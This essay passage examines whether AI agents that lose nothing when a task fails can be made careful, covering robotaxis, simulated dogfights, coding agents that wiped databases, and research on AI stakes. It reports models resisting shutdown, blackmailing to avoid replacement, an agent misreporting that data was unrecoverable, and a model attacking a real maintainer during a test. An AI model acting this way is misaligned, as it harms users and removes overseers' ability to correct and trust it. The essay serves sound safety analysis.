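Real systems also penalise behaviour such as breaking traffic rules and braking sharply, and engineers may train a model to learn the weight of each penalty instead of setting it by hand. These weights can also be wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two reasons why Waymos entered construction zones. Some cars misjudged the danger because they failed to recognise the zone. The other reason was an error in the weights, as the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

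Simulation lets engineers find some of these errors before anyone is hurt. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The company also checks each new version against safety criteria before releasing it. This testing is a selection mechanism like the one Taleb describes, but an unsafe version can fail thousands of times in simulation without killing anybody.

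When its software can't handle something, Waymo limits where its cars go. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits and updated the cars' maps until it had a proper remedy for the flooding problem. It first responded to the closed lanes by taking its cars off freeways. A nervous driver might likewise stay home on an icy day, but Waymo's staff decide for every car at once.

### The AlphaDogfight trials

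In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials, a contest between eight teams' AI agents flying simulated F-16s armed only with guns. An agent from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, won the contest and then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot by five fights to none.

Heron trained its agent by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The agent practised against other agents in a huge number of simulated fights. To do damage, an aircraft had to keep its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. It could also lose by flying too low.

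Heron's agent repeatedly attacked head-on. Two aircraft flying at each other at 450 knots each close the distance at about 1,500 feet per second. The attacker has about 1.6 seconds to score, as the gap shrinks from 3,000 feet to 500. A third of a second later, the aircraft collide unless one turns away. American training rules forbid head-on gun attacks and require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart.

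One of DARPA's commentators, himself a fighter pilot, attributed the result to the agent's "superhuman aiming ability". Others pointed out that the simulator gave the agent its opponent's exact position, which a real pilot has to judge by eye or from imperfect sensors, and that the agent had no training rules to follow. A popular explanation was that software isn't afraid to die.

Fear of dying in the contest can't have made the difference, because the human pilot was sitting on the ground in a virtual-reality headset. But he had learned to fight in real aircraft, where a misjudged head-on pass kills both pilots, and he probably brought those habits with him. The agent had learned only in a simulator, where it could lose at most one fight by colliding. Perfect information helps explain why its head-on attacks succeeded, and the reward explains why it kept making them.

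The runner-up, from Lockheed Martin, is better evidence that the reward matters. Its engineers used different rewards to train one part of their agent to shoot aggressively and another to shoot conservatively. Both parts flew the same simulated aircraft, and neither could die.

Nobody could be hurt, and flying straight at the opponent was a good way to win, so it would be unfair to call Heron's agent reckless. The same behaviour would be reckless in a real aircraft on a training flight.

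### The X-62A

DARPA and the Air Force next put AI agents in control of the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it. The agents first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour.

This time the agents had to obey the training rules. Engineers can teach an agent such a rule by penalising it during training for coming too close to the other aircraft. They can also add a separate system that overrides the agent, which is safer in situations that training didn't cover. The X-62A had such a system, and safety pilots on board could take over at any moment. According to DARPA, they never needed to during the dogfights. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of the aircraft's critical software over 21 test flights,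 so the agents that won in simulation were far from ready for a real aircraft.

The safety pilots could have died if the X-62A crashed, which gave them and the engineers a strong reason to insist on the rules. That risk gave the AI agents no such reason, because they could not die in a crash, whether real or simulated.

Some new combat aircraft have no seat for a safety pilot. Two American prototypes designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, made their first flights in August and October 2025. That December, Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28 shot down a target drone with a missile during a test in Australia.

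Commanders want to send uncrewed fighters where they would not send a pilot, so designers may sensibly give little weight to avoiding the loss of one. They should still give great weight to avoiding a collision with the crewed fighter next to it. A human pilot's fear of dying discourages both outcomes, but engineers can weight them separately for an AI pilot and could forget one.

### Do people still supply the stake?

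A defender of skin in the game could object that people have been at risk all along, either in the vehicle or at the company that made it.

Passengers share a robotaxi's fate, but they don't drive it. Knowing that people will be inside may still influence the engineers. Comparing the crash rates of occupied and empty Waymos would show whether having someone on board affects the driving, but Teoh and colleagues could not do this because Waymo does not publish separate mileage for the two.

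Having a person in the driver's seat doesn't guarantee care either. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A human operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and brake if necessary, but the NTSB found that the operator had been looking at a phone. Uber had also made the software wait a second before emergency braking, which gave up some protection to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms.

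A more serious objection is that the company has its own stake in safety. Waymo owns its robotaxis and has no human driver to share the blame, so it can expect to pay when its software injures someone. Its parent, Alphabet, can cover very large claims, so Waymo is not judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. Liability also gives the company a reason to protect pedestrians as well as passengers, whereas a human driver's fear of being hurt gives little reason to avoid hitting pedestrians. Regulators can also shut a company down. Cruise, a robotaxi firm owned by General Motors, lost its California permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly.

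All this gives people at Waymo a good reason to choose a high W and to pay for testing. Cruise had the same reason, but its engineers did not foresee an accident that happened in San Francisco in October 2023. Another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. The engineers had designed the car to pull over after a collision, which is normally the safe thing to do, but the software did not recognise that a person was underneath. Cruise gave up its robotaxis the following year.

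Waymo's problems on freeways show that a company's stake in safety can make it cautious, but also that this has limits. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped using freeways in every city in November 2026, though only California had ordered it to. It was the second time that year that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in the state. Waymo had been working since April to keep its cars out of closed lanes, with its permit and reputation at risk, but seven months later they were still driving into them.

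## Software agents that can be copied and restored

A crash damages the robotaxi itself, but an AI agent that works only with software may lose nothing when a task goes wrong, because its operator can restart it a moment later. Coding agents are a common example. These language models write programs and run commands on a user's computer or a company's servers, and some of those commands permanently destroy data.

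### What an agent can lose

An instance is one running copy of a model. Thousands of instances may run at once, all using the same weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. A checkpoint is a saved state from which an operator can restore a model or an agent's work. An agent that fails could lose any of five things.

| What is at stake | When the agent loses it | How people can replace it |
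|---|---|---|
| The running instance | When the task ends, well or badly | Start another from the same weights |
| Its memory of the task | When nobody saves it | Load a saved copy |
| Work since the last checkpoint | When the agent crashes or spoils the work | Do the work again |
| The deployment (the model's use by customers) | When the company withdraws the model | Offer the model again |
| The weights | When the company retrains or deletes the model | Load an old copy, if one exists |

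A possible loss can make someone careful only if care helps to avoid it. An instance of an agent normally ends soon after its task, whether it repaired a database or deleted it, so its own end gives it no reason to be careful. A mistake can also destroy the work done since the last checkpoint, but the user bears that loss.

A company may withdraw or retrain a model that does enough damage, so the last two rows also depend on performance. But one instance has very little influence over either. If the model does a million tasks a day, one task is a much smaller share of its record than one parachute is of a rigger's 750.

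### Which loss would be the agent's own?

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a human version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine scans a traveller's body, destroys it and builds an exact replica on Mars, who remembers the traveller's life. Parfit argued that this is about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters is that someone continues the traveller's memories, intentions and character. In another version, the machine leaves the original alive on Earth but damages their heart, so they will die within days while the replica lives on. Parfit thought even this was about as good as ordinary survival, though he found that hard to believe.

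If Parfit was right, a pilot with an up-to-date replica on the ground would have much less to fear from a crash, so passengers without replicas would have less reason to be reassured by the pilot's presence.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy of "ems", which are software copies of human brains. An em with a short job makes a copy of itself, called a spur, which does the job and then ends. Hanson expects many ems to see a spur's ending as more like forgetting a few hours than dying. A spur with that attitude might be careful for the sake of the em it came from, but it would not be careful for its own sake.

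*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2022) recommends storing enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later, and ideally the full state of each instance when it ends. If AI systems have interests, this would protect those interests. It would also remove most of what an instance could lose by failing.

A language model's statements about itself are poor evidence of what it would count as its own death. In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a chatbot that talks about wanting to survive is playing a part learned from human writing, in which characters usually want to survive. Depending on the prompt, the same model will describe itself as a single conversation, the weights or a character that many instances share.

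For safety, whether a restored copy is the same agent may matter less than what affects the system's behaviour. Pilots fear a crash without needing a theory of identity. An AI system has no inherited fear of this kind, so its training determines which losses, if any, influence what it does.

### Incentive, selection, sensation and signal

In the earlier formula S = s + λN, a restorable agent's own stake, s, is close to zero, so its caution has to come from λ, the weight it gives to harm to others. Training can raise λ by penalising harmful actions. Unlike a pilot's fear of a crash, the penalty operates only during training, when it changes the agent's parameters. The finished agent may still act cautiously even though it faces no further penalty.

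Selection among AI agents acts on versions of a model. When a reckless driver dies, the remaining drivers are safer on average. But shutting down an instance that deleted a database leaves every other instance of that model just as likely to delete one, until the company retrains or replaces the model. Companies may also select for the wrong trait. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the way people train and choose AI agents can lead to undesirable behaviour. If customers prefer the agent that finishes fastest, the next version may be hastier.

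Software agents lack the sensation mechanism. A live database and a test copy can look the same on a screen apart from their names. A human programmer's senses don't help much in telling them apart either, though dread may make the programmer check again. Engineers can give an agent a substitute for sensation by making the live system display a warning, much as a moving platform gives a remote pilot some feeling of the aircraft.

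A mechanic who flies in a helicopter they have repaired gives the crew evidence that the repair is sound, because the mechanic could be hurt if it failed. An agent's willingness to run a risky command is no evidence that the command is safe, because the agent loses nothing if it turns out badly. The agent's stated confidence might still be useful, but only if someone has measured how often the agent is right when it expresses that much confidence.

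### Practising in a world that resets

In reinforcement learning, agents often practise in episodes. After each one, the training software restores the environment, including anything the agent destroyed.

Suppose a coding agent earns one point for finishing a task and nothing otherwise. A careful method, which checks every command first, finishes 90 per cent of tasks in the time allowed. A hasty method finishes 95 per cent but wipes a database once in 10,000 tasks. Training favours the hasty method, because a wiped database scores the same as a task that ran out of time.

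Engineers could subtract points for wiping a database, but they would have to subtract more than 500 to outweigh the gain from the hasty method. That method gains 0.05 points per task and wipes a database once every 10,000 tasks on average, so it gains 500 points for each database it wipes. Even a large enough penalty has no effect if the agent never incurs it. In 1,000 practice tasks with the hasty method, there is a 90 per cent chance that no database gets wiped.

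A badly designed reward can even favor destruction over finishing a task. If an agent loses a point every minute and gains 20 for finishing, one with an hour of work left will lose 40 points overall by finishing and none by crashing the program at once.

Reinforcement-learning researchers have tried several remedies. In *Leave No Trace*, Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to do a task and also to return to where they started. Before each action, the system estimated whether the robot could still get back afterwards and abandoned the attempt if that looked unlikely. The robots needed fewer resets from outside.

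Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied how an agent that learns to avoid a disaster stops seeing examples of it, and may then forget the lesson and repeat the mistake. They trained a second network to recognise situations that come shortly before a disaster, and subtracted points when the agent entered one. This is a software version of the sensation mechanism, but the network needs some disasters to learn from.

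*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) proposes penalising an agent for making situations unreachable that it could still have reached if it had done nothing. Moving a file would bring a small penalty, because the agent can move it back, while deleting the only copy would bring a larger one. The paper tests the idea in small grid worlds, where a program can work out what remains reachable. On a company's servers, an agent may not know whether another copy of the file exists.

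### One flaw in every copy

Suppose a model has a flaw that causes one irreversible error in 10,000 tasks. At a million tasks a day, it makes about 100 such errors a day until somebody finds and fixes the flaw. If that takes a week, about 700 users lose something for good.

A human workforce with the same error rate would also make 100 errors a day. But people make mistakes for different reasons, and a manager would have to correct each person separately. The copies all have the same flaw, so one fix can reach every copy that the company controls. The flaw is also easier to notice when a million tasks a day go through one model, since a programmer who does 20 tasks a day would make this mistake only about once in two working years.

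The drawback is that copies can all fail together. Suppose a software update creates the same trap on 10,000 systems. If each system has a different human operator and one operator in 100 falls into the trap, about 100 systems fail. Now suppose copies of one model run all the systems, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has a flaw that makes it fall into the trap every time. The average is still 100 failures, but there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of 10,000.

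In practice, copies of an agent don't behave identically, because they receive different information and models generate text partly at random. Still, Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among similar agents as a risk. They also point out that developers can spread the huge cost of training a model over millions of instances, which gives the industry a strong reason to rely on a few models.

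Shared flaws also make it harder for agents to check each other's work. If a second person reviews every deletion and misses one mistake in ten, 100 mistakes a day become 10. A second copy of the same model might miss nearly all 100, because whatever made a bad deletion look sensible to the first copy could also mislead the second. SUBSAFE requires three separate authorities to approve a submarine's dive, which would add little if all three were copies of one engineer.

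### Deleted data

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and treated deletion as a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's machine that gave it control of the whole account, and Railway's system carried out the delete command immediately.

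The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the database or any backups, but had apparently restored everything by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that one of his reasons was that a single command could wipe the data and its backups without confirmation. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions they made on its website, and has now extended this to deletions made by software.

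Abdelwahab thinks that agents have no real sense of how much damage a command can do, and that after a mistake they tend to continue when a person would stop and ask for help. This is the impression of one company, whose own system had allowed the deletion. Abdelwahab does not compare how often agents and people make such mistakes.

In January 2017, an engineer working late at night at the code-hosting company GitLab deleted most of a live database after mistaking it for a standby copy. GitLab lost about six hours of data. The engineer had a reputation to lose but thought the data was expendable. Claude Opus 5 made a similar mistake in July 2026, when it took a live database for a test one. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that backups saved only part of the data.

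Some cases are harder to explain as confusion. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database although its user, Jason Lemkin, had repeatedly told it not to make changes, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version. He recovered the data anyway, Fortune (2025) reported, but he might have given up if he had believed the agent. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones and developing a mode in which the agent can only plan.

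In November 2025, Google's Antigravity deleted a user's entire drive while trying to clear a project's temporary files, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* (2025) reports that the user could not recover the files but had copies of most of them elsewhere. Users of another Google tool, Gemini CLI, had reported irreversible losses that July, according to OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025).

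An agent can work so fast that its user has little chance to step in. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to how the agent handled junctions, which are folders that redirect to other folders. A command aimed at one place can therefore destroy files somewhere else. In October 2026, an agent reportedly erased months of work on a television series weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

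These reports can't show how often agents delete data by mistake, because nobody has counted the similar tasks that agents completed safely. They do show that the losses are unequal. The operator could start a fresh instance of any of these agents immediately, but the victims could recover their data only if someone had kept a copy. Railway's 48-hour delay reduces this inequality by making the data restorable too, but no similar measure can bring back a person killed by an agent's mistake.

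### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that models had acted against real people outside its tests. AISI had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 a security exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

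In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Mythos 5 had stated that the maintainer was part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code, edited it and let the model continue. The edits, up to 16 at a time, suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. A simulator produced all outside responses, so nobody was in danger.

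The changes did not lower the attack rate, and Mythos 5 attacked in every sample even with all 16. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four changes were enough for it to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. The model could reach the right conclusion when asked but did not act on it during the task.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the summary also included a section saying not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The information about the maintainer was clearly not enough, though it may have had an effect the experiment could not detect, because a model might become somewhat less inclined to attack and still attack every time. Hospital staff, by contrast, used more soap and gel after a sign merely mentioned patients.

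Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 5 in 1 per cent. Two models never did. None of the eight has a body, so lacking one can't explain why they behaved so differently.

Comparisons between the models need some care. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the responses it received were fabricated, and might have acted differently in a real exercise. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that the exercise was a test. They may have become safer, or only better at recognising tests.

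The researchers suspect that training favoured finishing the task, but their evidence is indirect because they knew too little about how the companies had trained the models. They describe Mythos 5's thinking as "motivated reasoning". When asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave more invalid justifications than any other model, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Stockton Rush also explained away evidence against his plans, even though he was inside the submersible, so a physical stake does not reliably prevent this kind of reasoning.

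Saved states made the experiment possible. AISI could, roughly speaking, return Mythos 5 to an earlier point with one more piece of information as often as it liked, whereas nobody can return Rush to the morning of his last dive.

### Can anyone deter an AI system?

Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, quotes the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who argues that the risks of prison or of dying in an attack would not restrain a company controlled by an algorithm with no person in charge. The government would have nobody to imprison, and no friends or colleagues could talk the algorithm out of its plan. If the plan failed, the algorithm would lose only the resources it had spent. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, likewise warn that a powerful AI system outside human control might be impossible to deter or threaten.

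Copying makes punishment harder still. LoPucki gives the example of an algorithm with copies in three jurisdictions, where a court order against one copy has no effect on another. If the authorities have a 90 per cent chance of finding and closing any given copy, the chance that at least one survives is 10 per cent with a single copy, 65 per cent with ten and more than 99 per cent with 50. These figures assume that each search succeeds or fails independently, but copies of the same software probably behave alike, so a method that finds one may find most of the others.

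A threat could still deter such a system by endangering something it acts to keep or achieve, which need not be a body. An algorithm that pursued profit would have a reason to avoid a fine larger than the profit it expected. If its assets were too small to pay the fine, it would be judgment-proof, like Shavell's nuclear utility. If it did not predict the fine, the threat would fail, as it would with a person.

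Most agents today also have an owner whom a court can fine. The company that holds the weights can retrain a model instead of threatening it, an option no court has with a person. LoPucki's argument applies fully only to a system that nobody owns or can retrain.

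## Proposals to give AI systems something to lose

An AI agent that its operator can restart has almost nothing to lose, so some researchers propose giving AI systems a body they must protect or property that a court could take away. This might make the systems easier to deter, but they might also defend the body or property against the people responsible for them.

### Machines that must keep themselves intact

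A living body keeps its temperature and energy within the limits it needs to survive, a process called homeostasis. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose building machines on the same principle. Self-preservation would rank above such a machine's other goals, and signals about its own condition, similar to feelings, would help it decide what to do. The proposal draws on soft robotics, where engineers have made stretchable skins that detect where they are damaged.

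Like a pilot on board, a robot like this would have a reason to avoid a crash and bodily signals to warn of one. But it would not necessarily protect anybody else. If a patient slipped while the robot was lifting them, it might let go to save its arm.

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, argue that vulnerability can also lead to empathy. They object that existing work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise or imitate emotions without being affected by them, a condition they compare to sociopathy. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, develop the idea for agents that learn by trial and error. Their agent would be "mortal", meaning it could enter states from which it never recovers, with no reset. They expect it to become wary of all drastic actions,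 and to look after others because others can help keep its options open.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested part of this in simulation. Two agents needed food, but only one could reach it. At each step, that agent could eat or pass food to its partner. The two shared a fate because the run ended for both if either stayed low on energy for ten steps in a row.

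The agent with the food still kept almost all of it. Its reward depended only on changes in its own energy, and the reward formula subtracted nothing when a run ended, so its partner's starvation cost it nothing. Letting it observe how hungry its partner was made no difference. It learned to share only when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's need to its own:

D = D_own + 0.5·D_partner.

Here D is the need the agent learns to reduce during training. The researchers chose the 0.5, which works like λ, the weight on other people's lives in the earlier accident formula.

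In a harder version, the agent had to carry the food across a grid and could see only its partner's outward expressions. Runs lasted about 360 steps when the agent only saw the expressions and about 2,600 when its partner's need also counted as its own. In a third version, either agent could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. This gave each a selfish reason to keep its partner alive, but agents without the shared need still didn't learn to help.

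These results count against the hope that vulnerability alone will produce care for others, though the simulations are very simple and more capable agents might work out that a living partner is useful. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this experiment and accept that extending an agent's needs to include its partner's seems to help. They also cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its freedom so that a pet could move around, again after its designers had included the pet's states with its own.

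Few agents outside such experiments have needs of this kind. The review *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) reports that artificial agents typically still rely on goals that people set for them and do not regulate themselves.

A self-protective robot would also be less useful for dangerous work. A fire brigade sends a robot into a burning building so that no firefighter has to go, and a robot that puts its own survival first has a reason to stay outside.

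Backups create another difficulty, because even if the robot's body were beyond repair, a company could load its software into a new one. To make the robot truly mortal, the company would have to delete everything the robot had learned whenever it had a fatal accident. If the company kept backups but trained the robot to treat its destruction as final, the robot might lose its caution if it found out about them.

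Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist being shut down or corrected. They argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shares people's priorities. But people and the agent could both value survival and still disagree about whether the agent should survive.

### Creating something that can suffer

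Man and Damasio want their machines to have equivalents of feelings. In Christov-Moore and colleagues' design, an agent that expects damage and cannot quickly prevent it would enter a state of stress, which would prompt it to change its behaviour. If the agent really felt this stress, its makers would have created distress to get a safer product, and copying the agent a million times could multiply that distress by a million.

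The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. There is no agreed test for whether a machine suffers, so a company could not easily show that its vulnerable robot was only behaving as if it were in pain.

The welfare objection also gives a reason to doubt that AI systems need to be vulnerable at all. If the safety benefit depends on real feelings, the machine has to suffer to produce it. If a number that represents damage works just as well, engineers can attach that number to harm to people, as the 0.5 in Yoshida and Man's formula does for the partner, instead of to damage to the machine's own body.

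A supporter could answer that an agent with losses of its own would understand other people's losses better and protect them in situations its designers had not foreseen. Researchers could test this by training some agents to protect both themselves and a partner, training others to protect only the partner, and putting both groups in an unfamiliar environment. If the self-protective agents protected their partners better, vulnerability would have contributed something that a direct penalty for harm to the partner had not.

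### Property that a court could take

An AI system could have something to lose without having a body. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting future AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. Their proposal concerns systems that can carry out long-term plans on their own and whose goals differ from what people want.

Under present law, an AI system's owner may shut it down or retrain it at will, and would have good reason to replace it with a more obedient one. Salib and Goldstein therefore doubt that punishment would deter the system, since it would already expect to be shut down and have nothing more to lose. They model the conflict between people and AI systems as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and they count shutting down or retraining a system as an attack by people.

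| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they left one another alone. This result depends only on the order of the numbers.

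Salib and Goldstein want to make peace more valuable through trade. People might supply computing power, for example, in return for medical discoveries. Suppose future trade is worth an extra T to each side if neither attacks. Peace is then worth 3,000 + T, which is better than attacking a peaceful opponent if T is more than 2,000. Once an AI system has property and future earnings, a court can also fine it, with larger fines for more serious offences.

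Trade doesn't make peace certain, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, which pays 1,000 instead of 0. Each side needs to believe that the other will be peaceful with a probability of at least

1,000/(T − 1,000).

The required probability is 50 per cent if T is 3,000 and falls to 10 per cent if T is 11,000. Salib and Goldstein see legal rights partly as a way for people to make their peaceful intentions believable.

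They reject the simpler idea of a right not to be shut down. Such a right benefits the AI system only by making people worse off, so the system would have reason to doubt that people would honour it once doing so went against their interests. A contract that benefits both sides is more credible.

An AI system that owns property could also become more dangerous, since it could spend its money on weapons, political influence or improving itself. Salib and Goldstein reply that only an extremely powerful system would gain nothing from trade and have no reason to fear a fight. They would forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and would not give them a right to copy themselves.

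In one of their own examples, the terms of peace still depend heavily on each side's power. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer an even split. If the AI system had a 95 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 76 per cent, and people could keep the peace only by accepting 24 per cent or less. The threat of losing its property might still deter the system from starting a war, but people would have little bargaining power.

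A simpler objection is that Salib and Goldstein assume AI systems and people are already in conflict. Their case is strongest for a system that its owner cannot reliably control. If the owner can safely retrain the system, giving it property creates an interest that the owner would then have to respect or override.

### Deposits and reputations

Engineers are already designing markets in which software agents hire and pay each other. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes several of the standards that make this possible. x402, launched in May 2025, lets software pay for data or computing power over the web. ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025, adds public registers of agents' identities and reputations.

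A good reputation gives an agent something to lose because it attracts future work. It also attracts bigger jobs, which give the agent more to steal. In a simplified version of Gatta and colleagues' model, cheating pays if

G > R + K + B,

where G is the gain from cheating once, R is how much more the old reputation is worth than a fresh start, K is the cost of starting again and B is the deposit the agent forfeits.

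Suppose R is $3,000, K is close to zero and there is no deposit. The agent would not cheat on a $1,000 job, but a $5,000 job would tempt it. A deposit of more than $2,000 would remove the temptation. If agents could rebuild a reputation so quickly that R was only $500, even the $1,000 job would need a deposit. Reputation is therefore a weaker stake when agents can easily get new identities, much as the threat of deletion is weaker when an agent can be restored from a saved copy.

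Deposits have to be larger when cheating is hard to detect. If the market catches one fraud in four, deterring a fraud that gains $1,000 takes a deposit of more than $4,000. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents, calculates a deposit of $376,259 for one kind of high-risk task. An honest agent gets the money back, but locking it up costs about $360 a week at an interest rate of 5 per cent. *AgentCity* acknowledges that only participants with cheap capital could afford this. Gatta and colleagues add that a deposit can make honest work less profitable, so an honest agent may put less effort into it.

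Most of these schemes take money from a person or company. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard under which a neutral account holds the fee until someone has checked the agent's work. When an agent must handle the customer's money, the customer can also buy cover from an underwriter, who promises compensation and may require a deposit from the agent's provider. The provider then has a reason to choose a reliable model and test it. The model itself loses nothing unless its developers have trained it to protect the provider's money.

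*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests making agents forfeit computing time, but leaves the details to later work. An agent would avoid this loss only if it was trying to do something that needed the computing time, and a company would probably replace what the agent had forfeited, so the loss may be less the agent's own than it seems.

Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so fines and imprisonment may have no effect on them. He warns that giving them these values could backfire. An agent that cared about its own money could favour its own interests over its client's, the conflict that the law on human agents tries to prevent. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down.

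### What models do when someone plans to replace them

Experiments suggest that this last danger exists even when no one deliberately gives the model a stake. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. In a version where the model's goal also conflicted with the company's plans, Claude Opus 4 made this threat in 96 per cent of runs.

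Anthropic also removed the conflict over goals and left only the threat of replacement. Models still sometimes resorted to blackmail, so pursuit of their assigned goal does not fully explain the behaviour. But the artificial scenario put the compromising secret in front of the model and left few other ways to prevent the replacement, so the rates do not show how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use.

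The models may also have treated the exercise as fiction, though one result makes this less likely. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in 7 per cent of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. The comparison is not conclusive, because the researchers did not randomise whether the model believed the situation was real.

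Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish used a simpler test in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). While solving simple maths problems on a computer, a model was notified that the computer would soon shut down. It could allow the shutdown or tamper with the shutdown program and continue working. Across more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, some hardly ever interfered and others often did. In the worst case, a model interfered in 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

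Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had examined an earlier version of this test and suspected that models resisted shutdown because they were confused. The instructions told the model to finish the problems and also to allow the shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. In the later experiments, clearer instructions reduced resistance in many models but not all.

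A model that interferes with being switched off may therefore be trying to finish its task rather than to survive. The difference matters more for choosing a remedy than for switching the model off. Clearer priorities should help if the model is confused about its instructions, while an assurance that it will not disappear might help if it is acting to avoid replacement.

Anthropic gave such an assurance in November 2025, when it promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It cited the possible welfare of models and their behaviour in tests where they faced replacement. The promise gives an AI system less to lose, since it makes retirement less final. Because storing weights is cheap, the promise is easier to believe than the right against shutdown that Salib and Goldstein criticise.

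The promise to store a model's weights may not change much for a model trying to finish a task, because stored weights do nothing until somebody runs them again. It also doesn't protect a running instance or its memory, which may be what the model's behaviour tends to preserve. A good test would be to repeat the replacement experiments, tell only some of the models about the promise, and see whether those models resist less.

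### Leaving the loss with people

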